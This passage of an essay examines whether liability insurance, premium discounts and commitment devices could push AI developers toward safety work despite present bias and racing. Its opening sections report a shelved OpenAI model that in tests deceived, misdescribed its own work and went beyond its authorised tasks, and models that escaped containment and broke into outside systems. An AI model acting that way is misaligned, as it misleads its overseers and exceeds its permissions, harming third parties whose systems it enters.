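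In late September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than the previous version, sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

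The decision had an immediate commercial cost. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, and OpenAI dropped it a day before its annual developer conference. The cancellation also interrupted a very fast run of releases. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

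OpenAI's cancellation of Astra's debut shows that developers do not always put the release date first. A weaker version of the theory could still be true, because some of Astra's faults were ones customers would notice. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than before but did not tell users clearly what work it had done. Few businesses would want an agent like that. By Trout's argument, developers will spend money on this kind of problem anyway, so the case is a poor guide to how they treat rare harm to strangers.

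A better test is OpenAI's decision, a week earlier, to temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. The pause slowed the company's own development, while the danger was largely to outsiders. But the pause came after the damage had started. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that since July two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while another had got into Australia's health system database. A company that acts after a recent accident may still neglect accidents that have not happened yet. The same article calls the shelving of Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds.

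Earlier in September, Anthropic's leaders had urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. This looks more like a race than present bias. A company in a race wants its rivals bound too, because it would lose customers by slowing down alone, whereas a company that only had trouble keeping to its own plans could try to bind itself. But leaders may also call for a general slowdown because it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing.

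### What a stock market listing could change

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public, which would expose them to the quarterly pressure that Graham and colleagues describe. Whether a developer meets its forecast for the quarter could depend on when it releases a major model, and six more weeks of testing could push the revenue into the next quarter.

Research on workplace safety partly supports this worry. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which safety improved over the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. A 2023 study found that injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who bet on a fall in the share price. The buyout study suggests that listing a company might make it less safe, but private-equity owners have a special reason to improve safety because they plan to sell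 the company and buyers will examine its record. For the same reason, a developer may be unusually careful in the months before it lists.

Public scrutiny can also encourage preventive work. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal oversight is weak, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts can look up injury rates, but they would find it much harder to notice that an AI developer had cut a safety test from six weeks to two unless the developer had to disclose it.

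Private developers are under pressure now too, because investors who pay 75 times revenue expect very fast growth, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. In Graham and colleagues' survey, young and unprofitable companies cared less about earnings than others, so a newly listed developer that is still losing money might worry more about revenue or the number of users. Trying to increase either would also give it a reason to release early.

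Much would depend on what developers promise investors. The executives in the survey worried more about the consequences of missing a target when their companies gave more earnings guidance, and Graham and colleagues recommend less quarterly guidance. A developer would find it easier to take the extra six weeks if it had never told investors which quarter its next model would arrive.

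## How a premium rewards safety work and how coverage weakens the incentive

An insurer can make skipping preventive work more expensive only if the policy's price or terms depend on that work. But coverage also reduces what an accident costs the company, which weakens its incentive to do the work. The two effects are easiest to compare first in a company whose managers judge the risk correctly, have no present bias and face no quarterly targets.

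### How an insurer sets the premium

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

premium = expected insured loss × (1 + loading)

The expected insured loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the insurer would pay on it. The loading is a percentage added to it for the insurer's expenses and profit. The developer in the first section has a 4 percent chance of an accident that would cost its insurer $50 million, so the expected insured loss is $2 million. With a loading of 25 percent, the premium is $2.5 million. If the insurer learns that the developer ran the test, which halves the chance, the premium falls to $1.25 million. The calculations below leave out the loading because much of it covers costs that the test doesn't change.

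The formula is based on claims rather than harm, so a precaution that protects people who would never sue does not lower the premium. A company can also reduce its expected claims without making anyone safer, for instance by destroying records of its own negligence. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damning information. Clearer and stricter liability rules reduce the opportunities to cut claims this way.

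Insurers estimate the expected loss in several ways. In class rating, they group similar policyholders and charge them all the same rate. In judgment rating, an underwriter judges each case individually because there are no good statistics, as with a new technology. In merit rating, the insurer adjusts the class rate for the policyholder's own record. A class rate alone does not reward care. Malpractice insurers generally price by the type and location of a doctor's practice, according to *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, so a careful surgeon pays about as much as a careless one nearby.

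### When the insurer can see the precaution and when it cannot

People once considered liability insurance immoral because of moral hazard. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, quotes the law professor André Tunc's remark that it "would have been unthinkable" at the start of the nineteenth century, and notes that the Soviet Union banned it completely. By 1990, liability insurers in the United States were making more than 90 percent of payments to people injured by others' wrongdoing.

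The insurer may not see what the policyholder does after buying the policy. The economists Arnott and Stiglitz point out that an insurer that observes only the accident can only insure against the accident itself. It cannot pay more to a customer who was careful, so the customer will normally take too little care.

Shavell gives the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. In this model, victims always sue, the injurer can always pay, and insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

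If the insurer can see whether the buyer takes the precaution, the premium for full cover is $10,000 without it and $7,000 with it. The precaution costs the buyer $1,000 and saves $3,000 in premium, so full cover doesn't weaken the incentive to take it.

If the insurer cannot see whether the buyer takes the precaution, a fully covered buyer gains nothing by taking it. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000. If the buyer takes out only $60,000 of cover, the precaution saves the buyer $1,200 on average (3 percent of the remaining $40,000), which is more than it costs. The insurer therefore expects the buyer to take it and charges for a 7 percent risk, or $4,200. Including the precaution and uninsured losses, the buyer's average cost is $8,000, compared with $10,000 for full cover. Someone who badly fears losing $40,000 might still choose full cover and skip the precaution. In general,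 Shavell finds, people buy partial cover and take some care, but less than would be ideal.

Even then, Shavell sees no reason for the state to restrict liability insurance, because victims in this model are fully compensated either way. This result, which goes back to *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982), holds only if injurers are always sued and can always pay. If they can escape liability or cannot afford the damages, compulsory insurance may increase care when insurers can monitor it, while banning insurance may increase care when they cannot. So for a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe, the right policy could depend on how well insurers can monitor its care.

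### How much of the saving has to come back

Most insurers see some of what their customers do. To cover the cases in between, take the fix from the earlier sections, which costs 6 and cuts the expected loss by 10. The policy covers a share *k* of the loss. The insurer passes back a share θ (theta) of its own saving by lowering the premium. The company gains 10 × (1 − k) on the losses it still bears and 10 × kθ on its premium, so it makes the fix if

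(1 − k + kθ) × 10 > 6

| Share of the loss covered (k) | Gain with a flat premium | θ needed for the fix to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None: there is no premium |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | None: the company makes the fix anyway |
| 0.5 | 5 | Above 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Above 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Above 0.6 |

With full cover and a flat premium, the company would not make even a fix that cost 1. With 80 percent cover, the insurer has to return more than half of its savings on claims through a lower premium.

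The insurer has to pass back a larger share of its saving when a test's benefit is closer to its cost. With a flat premium, the developer in the first section skips its $3.5 million test, even though its policy covers only a quarter of the loss. It will run the test only if the insurer lowers the premium by more than half of the $1 million that the test saves the insurer.

If θ is at most 1, the term in brackets is also at most 1, so the discount can at best restore the incentive the company had without insurance. This supports Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance created. But the objection is strongest for a company that knows its risks and expects to pay for all the harm it causes. A company that could not pay for all the harm would ignore part of it if uninsured, but would pay a premium for that part if insured. A company can also learn from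 a discount about a precaution it had overlooked. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* calls insurance prices highly credible signals, because an insurer that gets them wrong loses money. For managers with present bias, it also matters when the discount arrives.

θ can be very low in practice. Schwarcz (2026), in *Collective Coverage*, cites California figures from August 2023, when only 14 of 102 home insurers offered discounts to owners who protected their own property against wildfire. Some insurers have raised premiums or withdrawn cover from homeowners who had taken well-supported precautions. Schwarcz puts part of the blame on one-year policies, which do not reflect risks that grow over decades. Another cause is that insurers sell to one household at a time, while some of the best measures, such as controlled burns, protect a whole community. State price regulation also distorts premiums.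 On the other hand, Ben-Shahar and Logue report in their Cato Institute article that insurers in Florida give substantial discounts for storm shutters and for metal clips that hold down the roof. Home insurance differs from liability insurance, but a developer's policy also usually lasts a year, and some AI safety research also protects more than the company that pays for it.

### What each tool rewards

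**Discounts for listed precautions** let each company compare the discount with its own costs, so those that can take a precaution cheaply do so and others decline. Ben-Shahar and Logue prefer this to a uniform rule. But a company gains nothing from an unlisted precaution, and little from doing a listed one well if the insurer checks only that it exists. To set the discounts, the insurer also has to know roughly what each precaution is worth. According to *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, insurers that cover company directors against shareholder lawsuits give no discounts for specific precautions, and the price differences between their customers are small compared with the liabilities.

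**Experience rating** rewards a record with few or small claims, so the insurer does not need to know which precautions work. In US workers' compensation insurance, the insurer multiplies the premium by a factor that compares the employer's past losses with those of similar employers. The calculation typically uses three years of losses, excluding the most recent year. Employers can also improve their record by hiding claims. To discourage this, many states count only 30 percent of the cost of injuries that needed treatment but no paid time off.

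**Retrospective rating** ties the final premium to losses during the policy year itself, often between a minimum and a maximum. It rewards a year with low losses more directly, although the final bill may take months or years to settle. The maximum weakens the reward for preventing disasters. If an accident could raise the premium from $1 million to at most $5 million, the test would save the developer only $80,000 on average (2 percent of $4 million).

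**Deductibles, limits and coinsurance** (where the policyholder pays a fixed percentage of each loss) reward any precaution that works, whether or not the insurer can see it, because they leave part of the loss with the policyholder. Under the developer's policy, the test saves the developer an average of $200,000 in losses below the deductible and $2.8 million in losses above the limit. Most of the incentive therefore comes from the limit, and that part disappears if nobody collects above it. Drivers and doctors almost never pay claims out of their own pockets, even when the damages exceed their cover, but claimants have more reason to pursue a rich developer.

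Leaving part of a loss with the policyholder can also weaken the insurer's incentive to fight a claim. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, gives this as one reason why doctors carry almost complete cover, although theory predicts that they should share the losses.

**Conditions of cover** reward reaching a minimum standard but not exceeding it. The insurer only has to know that a precaution is worth requiring. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard in the 2010s.

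Customers may resist such supervision. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* recounts a senior insurance official's story about a corporate customer that received detailed advice from his or her company on preventing shareholder lawsuits. The customer sent the advice back and did not want it in its files. Executives buy this insurance with shareholders' money and can choose a policy without such supervision. An AI developer's executives could do the same unless investors, customers or the law required a stricter policy.

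**Refusal to insure** rewards care only if the insurer turns away careless applicants and accepts careful ones. Refusal is a serious threat where people need cover. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, gives the examples of driving, getting a mortgage and practising medicine or law.

An industry-wide exclusion does not reward care. In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal". In the formula, an exclusion sets *k* to zero, which removes the moral hazard but also the insurer's reason to help prevent harm. For example, liability insurers exclude deliberate shootings and do almost nothing to prevent gun violence.

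**Denying claims** can replace checking precautions in advance. Shavell notes that an insurer can write a precaution into the policy and investigate only after an accident, as long as it can then find out what the policyholder did. If the policy requires the test and the developer skips it, the developer risks bearing the whole $200 million, an expected loss of $8 million. If it runs the test, its expected loss is $3 million. Running the test therefore saves it an expected $5 million, even though nobody checks beforehand and the premium never changes. This is more than the $4 million of harm that the test prevents, because a developer that skips the test also loses its coverage.

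Ben-Shahar and Logue add that this is cheaper than inspecting everyone, since few policyholders make a claim, and that it encourages honest applications. They acknowledge that an insurer might ask vague questions to give itself an excuse not to pay. If the policyholder is short of money, a denied claim can also leave the victims with nothing. The threat of denial has little effect on managers who do not believe an accident will happen.

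### Why a clean record says little about rare disasters

Experience rating works when claims are frequent. If careful companies have about 20 small claims a year and careless ones have about 40, an insurer can usually tell them apart from one year's count.

Now suppose the chance of a major accident is 2 percent a year for a developer that runs its tests and 4 percent for one that does not. The insurer cannot tell which kind a developer is and thinks both equally likely, so it assumes a 3 percent chance and charges $1.5 million for $50 million of cover. After ten years without an accident, the insurer's estimate of the probability that the developer runs its tests has risen only from 50 to 55 percent, and the premium has fallen by about $50,000. It would take 107 years without an accident for the insurer to be 90 percent sure that the developer runs its tests, and a developer's models and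 methods change completely in far less time.

An insurer also learns little from an accident. If one happens in the first year, the probability that the developer skips its tests rises to 67 percent, and the premium rises to $1.67 million. Running its tests makes that increase only two percentage points less likely, so it saves the developer about $3,400 for each year the higher premium would last. Real insurers may react more sharply, because a disaster can change their view of a whole industry. For example, affordable terrorism cover became scarce after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But raising premiums for every company does not reward those that are careful.

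Delay makes the record even less useful. Trout's example is asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to mass lawsuits decades later. By then, a company may have closed or changed its practices, and the insurer cannot correct the premiums it charged. Some scholars suggest that underwriters deliberately underprice such risks to win business now and leave the losses to their successors. If so, short tenure can distort decisions at insurers as well as at developers.

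The alternative is to base the premium on inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium by a factor they determine during inspections. An AI developer's insurer would likewise have to judge safety directly.

### When insurers pay for prevention themselves

An insurer can also reduce claims by paying for research, writing safety standards or lobbying for stricter laws. Whether this is profitable depends on how much of the benefit the insurer keeps. The research project in the previous section costs $10 million and would cut expected losses by $4 million at each of five developers. An insurer that bears 60 percent of one developer's losses would save $2.4 million, so it would not fund the project. An insurer that bears 60 percent of the losses at all five would save $12 million and might fund it. One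 that covers all five but bears only a quarter of their losses would save $5 million and would not. The insurer therefore needs both a large share of the market and policies that cover much of each developer's losses.

The insurer also has to keep the savings long enough to recover its costs. Trout, following Abraham and Schwarcz, points out that rivals can wait for one insurer to make its customers safer and then offer those customers a lower premium. A monopoly insurer does not have this problem, nor does a group of insurers that fund the work together, as car insurers did.

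US car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that crashes new cars and publishes the results. Buyers use its ratings to choose safer cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve their designs. Ben-Shahar and Logue say the ratings are often stricter than the government's and cover more, such as the strength of a car's roof as well as its risk of rolling over. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

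According to Trout, insurers took on this work because hundreds of millions of drivers could not easily organise it, and people have less reason to trust a manufacturer's rating of its own cars. As with Lojack, insurers also gain from improvements that mainly protect other people's cars, such as headlights that do not dazzle oncoming drivers.

Car insurers do much less for individual customers. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* found no examples of prevention services tailored to a particular driver, only general advice such as wearing a seat belt. A single driver's policy is too small to justify more, but an AI developer's could be large enough. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive disproportionate attention from insurers.

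Trout calls the car insurers' cooperation an exception. Insurers that cover directors against shareholder lawsuits do almost no research into prevention. A blog post from LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that liability alone does not lead developers to fund safety research that everyone can use, so shared funding would be especially useful for AI. A mutual has the strongest reason to provide that funding, because the developers that own it benefit from the whole $20 million reduction in losses, including the part their policies do not cover.

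Drivers want to survive a crash, so they will pay for a car with a better safety rating even without a discount. The victims of a rare AI accident may be strangers who never chose the model, so a public rating would do less to protect them unless customers or insurers acted on it.

A dominant insurer may even prefer not to improve safety. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with the industry's usual practice. If new research shows that the usual practice is inadequate, every company the insurer covers becomes easier to sue. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst companies up to the existing standard but to have less interest in raising that standard. Strict liability would remove this conflict, because the insurer would pay for the harm even if the practice that caused it was common.

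## When a premium works as a commitment device

For managers with present bias, when a discount arrives can matter as much as its size. A safety-linked premium works as a commitment device if it makes skipping safety work expensive at the time managers decide whether to do it. An annual policy with a discount at renewal often fails to do this.

### When the discount arrives

Suppose managers with a β of 0.5 are considering the fix from the earlier sections, which costs 6 now and saves 10 next period. An insurer covers the whole loss and passes its full saving of 10 back to the company.

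If the insurer gives the discount of 10 at the next renewal, it is worth 5 to the managers today. That is less than the fix costs, so they put it off, and next period they do the same. An uninsured company with the same managers would also keep putting it off. If the insurer instead pays the 10 as soon as an inspector has verified the fix, the managers count it in full and do the work today. A renewal discount would have to exceed 12 to get them to do so, which is more than the insurer saves.

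| What the insurer offers for the fix | Value of the fix today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at the next renewal | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | The company delays |
| 13 at the next renewal | 0.5 × 13 − 6 = 0.5 | The company makes the fix, but the insurer loses 3 |
| 3 on verification and 7 at renewal | 3 + 0.5 × 7 − 6 = 0.5 | The company makes the fix |
| 10 on verification | 10 − 6 = 4 | The company makes the fix |

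If the company must repeat the work every period, the insurer has to bring forward only a little more than 2 of the 10. A one-off job requires a larger immediate discount, because the company can plan to do it next period and collect the same discount then. The managers value that plan at 2 today, so they would turn down the split offer in the third row and wait. Unless the offer expires, the immediate part must exceed 6, the whole cost of the fix.

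An early discount can do more than offset moral hazard. Uninsured managers value the benefit of the fix at 5, while insured managers who get the discount immediately value it at 10. Here the insurer corrects a problem that insurance did not create, which partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz's objection.

With a more typical β of 0.75, the managers would make the fix even if the discount came only at renewal. The timing of the discount therefore changes their decision only if their present bias is strong or the benefit of the fix is close to its cost.

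The effect also depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. The developer's $3.5 million test saves $1 million in premium and an average of $3 million in losses that the policy does not cover. If the developer receives the $1 million at renewal, it runs the test only if its managers' β is above 0.875. If the insurer pays the $1 million on verification, that threshold falls only to about 0.83. A policy that covered the full $200 million would let the insurer pay the whole $4 million on verification, so the developer would run the test at any β.

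### Preconditions, cancellation and denied claims

An insurer can also refuse cover until the company has done the work. *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2015) describes the factory mutuals, fire insurers that textile mill owners began to set up in 1835. The mutuals inspected factories before issuing a policy and again while it was in force, and they cancelled the policies of poor risks. One of them, Spinners Mutual, insured only buildings with automatic sprinklers.

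A company with present bias may still not want the cover, because the premium is due now and any claim comes later. Suppose the expected loss is 20 without the fix and 10 with it, and the company gives later losses half weight. Staying uninsured and skipping the fix then feels like a cost of 10 today. Buying cover on condition of making the fix costs 16, with 6 for the work and 10 for the premium. So the company stays uninsured unless going without cover would cost it more than 6 today, for example because a customer will not sign a contract without proof of insurance.

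Homeowners often drop cover when nothing forces them to keep it. Of the 841,000 new policies that the US federal flood insurance programme sold in 2001, only 73 percent were still in force a year later and 49 percent after two years. Kunreuther attributes this to people treating insurance as an investment and feeling they have wasted the premium if they never claim. Whatever the reason, a precondition for insurance can only bind a company that needs the policy for something other than the cover itself.

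Adjusting the premium during the policy year would suit developers, who release models at any time. The policy could add a surcharge from the day a developer releases an untested model. Its managers would then face the charge at the same time as the gain from releasing early. The developer and insurer would have to agree on the surcharge when they sign the policy, and the insurer would have to find out about each release promptly.

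Cancellation works more like a deadline. Suppose an insurer will cancel a company's policy unless it installs a safeguard within 60 days. Managers with present bias may wait until the last week, but by then the loss of cover is almost immediate, and they will do the work if they need the cover enough. The delay then lasts two months instead of years. But the threat has to be believable, and an insurer that cancels a policy loses a customer. Governments also sometimes restrict cancellation. After Hurricane Andrew, a 1993 Florida law barred insurers from cancelling more than 5 percent of their homeowners' policies statewide in a year.

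Denying a claim is the last of these incentives to take effect, but it can still work because the loss is so large. Running a test that its policy requires saves the developer $5 million on average, so managers with a β above 0.7 would run it. The $1 million discount on verification would motivate only managers with a β of at least about 0.83.

Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, compare penalties with outright prohibitions. They consider a naive person working through a long project, who gives up if the remaining effort looks too great for the reward. They prove that well-chosen penalties can reduce the reward needed to keep this person going by a factor of up to 1/β compared with prohibitions. With a β of 0.5, half the reward could be enough. Someone who faces only a penalty can still imagine taking a shortcut later, which makes the project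 look easier than it is. Each time they reach a shortcut, the penalty deters them, so they may never pay it.

This is a reason to prefer surcharges to strict preconditions when a developer might otherwise abandon the safety work or the insurance. But Albers and Kraft assume that whoever sets the penalties gains nothing from them. An insurer keeps its surcharges, so it might profit from a surcharge that customers expect to avoid but end up paying.

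### Loans and multi-year policies

Some preventive work pays off only over several years. Suppose a fix costs 12 now and lowers the premium by 4 a year for the next five years. The total saving is 20, but managers with a β of 0.5 value it at 10 and refuse. If a lender pays the 12 and the company repays 3 a year for those five years, including interest, the company gains 1 a year, or 5 in total. The managers value this at 2.5 and accept. They would accept at any positive β because the plan has no present cost.

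In an example from Kunreuther with more realistic figures, a homeowner on the coast could pay $25,000 to raise the house by four feet, which would cut a risk-based flood premium from $4,000 a year to $520. The work would pay for itself in a little over seven years, but people in the United States stay in a home for about seven years on average, so many owners would move before breaking even. With a 15-year loan at 2.75 percent interest, the owner would repay $2,040 a year and save $3,480 on premiums, and would be $1,440 a year better off from the first year.

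An insurer that sells annual policies could withdraw the discount after a year and leave the owner with the loan. *Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) therefore proposes combining such loans, which deal with present bias, with policies that last 5, 10 or even 20 years and stay with the property when it is sold. The longer policy would assure the owner that the discount will continue.

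Customers with long policies would have to pay a fee for leaving early. In Jaffee and colleagues' example, fair cover costs 20 in the first year and either 10 or 30 in the second, depending on what scientists learn about the risk. The lower price has a 40 percent chance, so a fair fixed price is 21 a year. If the risk turns out to be low, rival insurers will offer cover for 10. A customer who switches to one of them has to pay a fee of 11, because otherwise the insurer would keep only the customers whose risk had risen.

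People seem to like fixed-price multi-year policies. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, ran an online experiment in which participants could insure against hurricane damage for one period or two, with real money at stake. At fair prices, more than five times as many chose the two-period policy.

Insurers have been less keen on long policies. Kunreuther's explanations include the possibility that regulators will hold prices down later, uncertainty about the cost of capital, and risks that change over time. Maynard and Ranger (2011), in *What role for 'long-term' insurance in adaptation?*, estimated that even if the risk were known and never changed, an insurer would need about 50 percent more capital for a ten-year policy than for an annual one, because it might have to pay several claims before the premiums came in. The annual premium would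 be about 5.5 percent higher. Commercial policies rarely last more than three years. Maynard and Ranger think loans tied to the property are more promising than long policies.

A fixed price for ten years would make even less sense for an AI developer, whose models and methods may be unrecognisable after two years. A narrower promise might be feasible, in which the insurer reprices the policy every year but guarantees a discount of, say, 20 percent for a particular safeguard for three years. Jaffee and colleagues suggest something similar for flood insurance, where the premium would adjust by a formula set in advance, using outside data that neither side can manipulate.

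Loans are also less useful to a developer than to a homeowner. A loan can pay for staff and computing power, but it cannot recover six weeks of lost sales or a lost lead over a rival. Large developers can already raise money, so if they skip worthwhile safety work, a shortage of cash is probably not the reason. Borrowing also doesn't help a manager meet an earnings target, because US companies generally have to deduct research costs from earnings in the quarter they incur them, even when they borrow the money.

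### Whether insurance brings costs forward

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose argument Trout discusses, say that insurance "delays the realization of liability costs". In their model, a company can fail because of poor profits or because of an accident. If poor profits are the bigger threat, the company spends too little on care, because safety spending makes that kind of failure more likely. They would rather require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets than rely on insurance, even if insurers could observe care perfectly.

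Trout replies that insurance spreads costs over time, bringing some forward and pushing others back. Suppose a company has a 4 percent chance each year of a $200 million accident. Uninsured, it pays nothing until the accident, then $200 million. With full cover at a fair price, it pays $8 million every year. If the accident happens in the third year, the insured company has paid $24 million by then, and the insurer may recover some of the rest through higher premiums later.

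So insurance makes developers start paying before any accident happens, but delays what they pay after one. Trout's reply is the more relevant one for preventive work, which has to be done before an accident. But paying earlier gives managers a reason to reduce the risk only if the premium depends on what they do.

Evans and Gilpatric's argument is stronger for a company close to failure. Ohlrogge followed about 350 US companies that eventually went bankrupt in *Down the Tubes* (2023). Their rate of releasing pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50 percent as they approached bankruptcy, and their compliance improved dramatically after they filed. A company that may not survive until the next renewal has little reason to work for a renewal discount, even if its managers have no present bias.

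Trout doubts that an asset requirement would help such a company, since it would add another threshold below which the company has to close. Trout points out that insurers have tools besides price, such as refusing cover. Still, Trout admits that it is unclear how insurance affects a company's fear of failure. Large premiums could keep the risk of accidents on managers' minds, or the cover could make an accident seem easier to survive.

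### Why companies may not buy commitment

Managers who know that they will lapse should, in theory, pay someone to hold them to their plans. In practice, very few people buy this kind of commitment. Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* offers an explanation. In one example, a one-hour job costs $5 for every day it remains undone, and an hour of the person's time is worth between nothing and $40 depending on the day, with an average of $20. If the present-bias parameter β is 0.7, even someone who fully understands their own bias would rather stay free to wait for a quiet day than set a deadline.

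A deadline is worth having if the value of the person's time varies less, but even then charging $5 to set it up removes most of the demand. People who underestimate their own bias want it even less. Laibson concludes that commitments may still attract people if they are free or nearly free. Liability insurance might meet that condition, because a developer that needs cover to win a customer gets the insurer's deadlines along with it.

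Cover can also create a self-control problem. Suppose the managers have a β of 0.8 and the premium is flat. If the company is uninsured, the fix saves it 10. The managers value that at 8 when the time comes to act, which is more than the cost of 6, so they make the fix. With 30 percent cover, the fix saves the company only 7. The managers still intend to make it when they buy the policy, because 7 is more than 6, but when the time comes they value the 7 at only 5.6 and put the fix off. Any level of cover between 25 and 40 percent causes this reversal.

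Ai, Zhao and Zhu (2020), in *Self-Control, Effort Procrastination, and Competitive Equilibrium in Insurance Markets*, find the same pattern in a market model. Above a certain level, more cover makes buyers procrastinate. Sophisticated buyers foresee this and will pay less for the larger policy than for a smaller one. Naive buyers do not, and insurers that recognise them offer them less cover at the low premium. Where the model assumes that insurers cannot tell the types of buyer apart, it also assumes that they cannot see precautions, so a discount for verified work might avoid the problem.

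Ai and colleagues also find that compulsory insurance makes every consumer better off only when the market shows adverse selection, where riskier customers buy more cover than safer ones. It does not benefit everyone under other market outcomes, such as when different types of customer all buy the same policy.

Longer contracts may not help either. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) models companies that sell to naive customers with present bias. The company offers a plan that requires a sacrifice soon for a large benefit later, and an easier option. Customers sign up intending to follow the plan, then take the easier option every time. In contracts about saving and spending, this does less harm the longer the contract lasts, because customers keep postponing the sacrifice until the last period, which is a small part of a long contract.

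The harm does not fade if customers can sign with several sellers at once, or if sellers do not know how biased their customers are. It also persists when the contract is about effort, because customers keep putting off some of the work for one more period. Preventive work is effort, and a developer can spread its cover across several insurers, so on this theory a ten-year policy would not stop it from procrastinating. An insurer could even exploit the procrastination, for instance by requiring a safeguard by June but allowing extensions for a fee that a naive developer never expects to pay. But the insurer would have less to gain from this than a credit card company, because it has to pay any claims that result from the missing safeguard.

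People who accept deadlines may not benefit from them. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019), students earned money for alphabetizing long lists of words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Many of those who could set themselves earlier, binding deadlines did so. But students with deadlines did not finish more lists than students without them, or finish sooner.

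Bisin and Hyndman attribute this partly to overconfidence. Many students started close to the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time, and those who gave up on one list seldom tried the next. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether deadlines help. If developers behave like these students, an insurer that cancels cover after a missed deadline could lose customers without improving safety. Present-biased students managed their time well when they had three lists but procrastinated when they had only one, so an insurer might do better to require a small test every month than a large one every year.

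### From consumers to companies

These models and experiments are about individuals, and some of their conclusions do not apply to companies. Ai and colleagues judge compulsory insurance by the welfare of the people who buy it. An AI accident may mostly harm people other than the buyer, so their result is not a strong argument against requiring developers to buy insurance.

The argument about timing carries over better, because it doesn't depend on why managers favour the present. An early premium discount would also change the decision of the two managers who discount the future at different rates. A manager who will leave in two years values a saving that arrives this year, whatever their present bias (β).

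A company's board can also impose a commitment on managers who would not choose one. Directors may see the need for a strict insurance policy before the managers do, but they have to insist on it rather than let the managers choose the insurance.

Accounting makes discounts less effective in companies. Accountants spread an annual premium over the policy year, so a $1 million discount adds only $250,000 to each quarter's earnings, while the $3.5 million test counts against a single quarter. Paying the discount early makes little difference. A manager worried about this quarter's earnings would probably respond more to a condition of cover than to a discount, especially if the company cannot sell its product without insurance.

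### Developers' own promises

Developers already make commitments without an insurer. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total allocation never came close to 20 percent. Goldman (2024) wrote that OpenAI was already folding the team into its wider research by the time of the report.

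OpenAI later said that it was still upholding the commitment. Critics replied that everyone had understood the computing power to be for this team. The vague terms made the dispute possible. According to Quartz's summary of the Fortune story, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent every year for four years or 5 percent a year.

The pledge looks much like the plan of a naive person with present bias. OpenAI gave up nothing on the day it made the pledge, but had to make a sacrifice later, each time the team asked for chips that somebody else wanted immediately. A race with rivals or a change of mind would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, the pledge had no clear schedule and no penalty for breaking it.

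An insurer could have supplied both. A policy might require the developer to give the team 5 percent of its computing power each year, with quarterly auditor reports and a surcharge for any shortfall. If managers refused the team's request for chips, the developer would then face the surcharge within months. But an insurer would include such a term only if it expected the research to reduce its claims, and much alignment research brings benefits years later or helps every developer equally. Insurers would have more reason to enforce promises about testing and security, which affect this year's claims.

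Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the safeguards they will have in place before they release a more dangerous model. However, a developer can change its own framework. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable in a race, but it means the commitment may be weakest when competition is most intense.

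Developers can also make their standards stricter, as OpenAI has done. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can hold itself to a costly standard without an insurer, at least when its tests reveal a problem.

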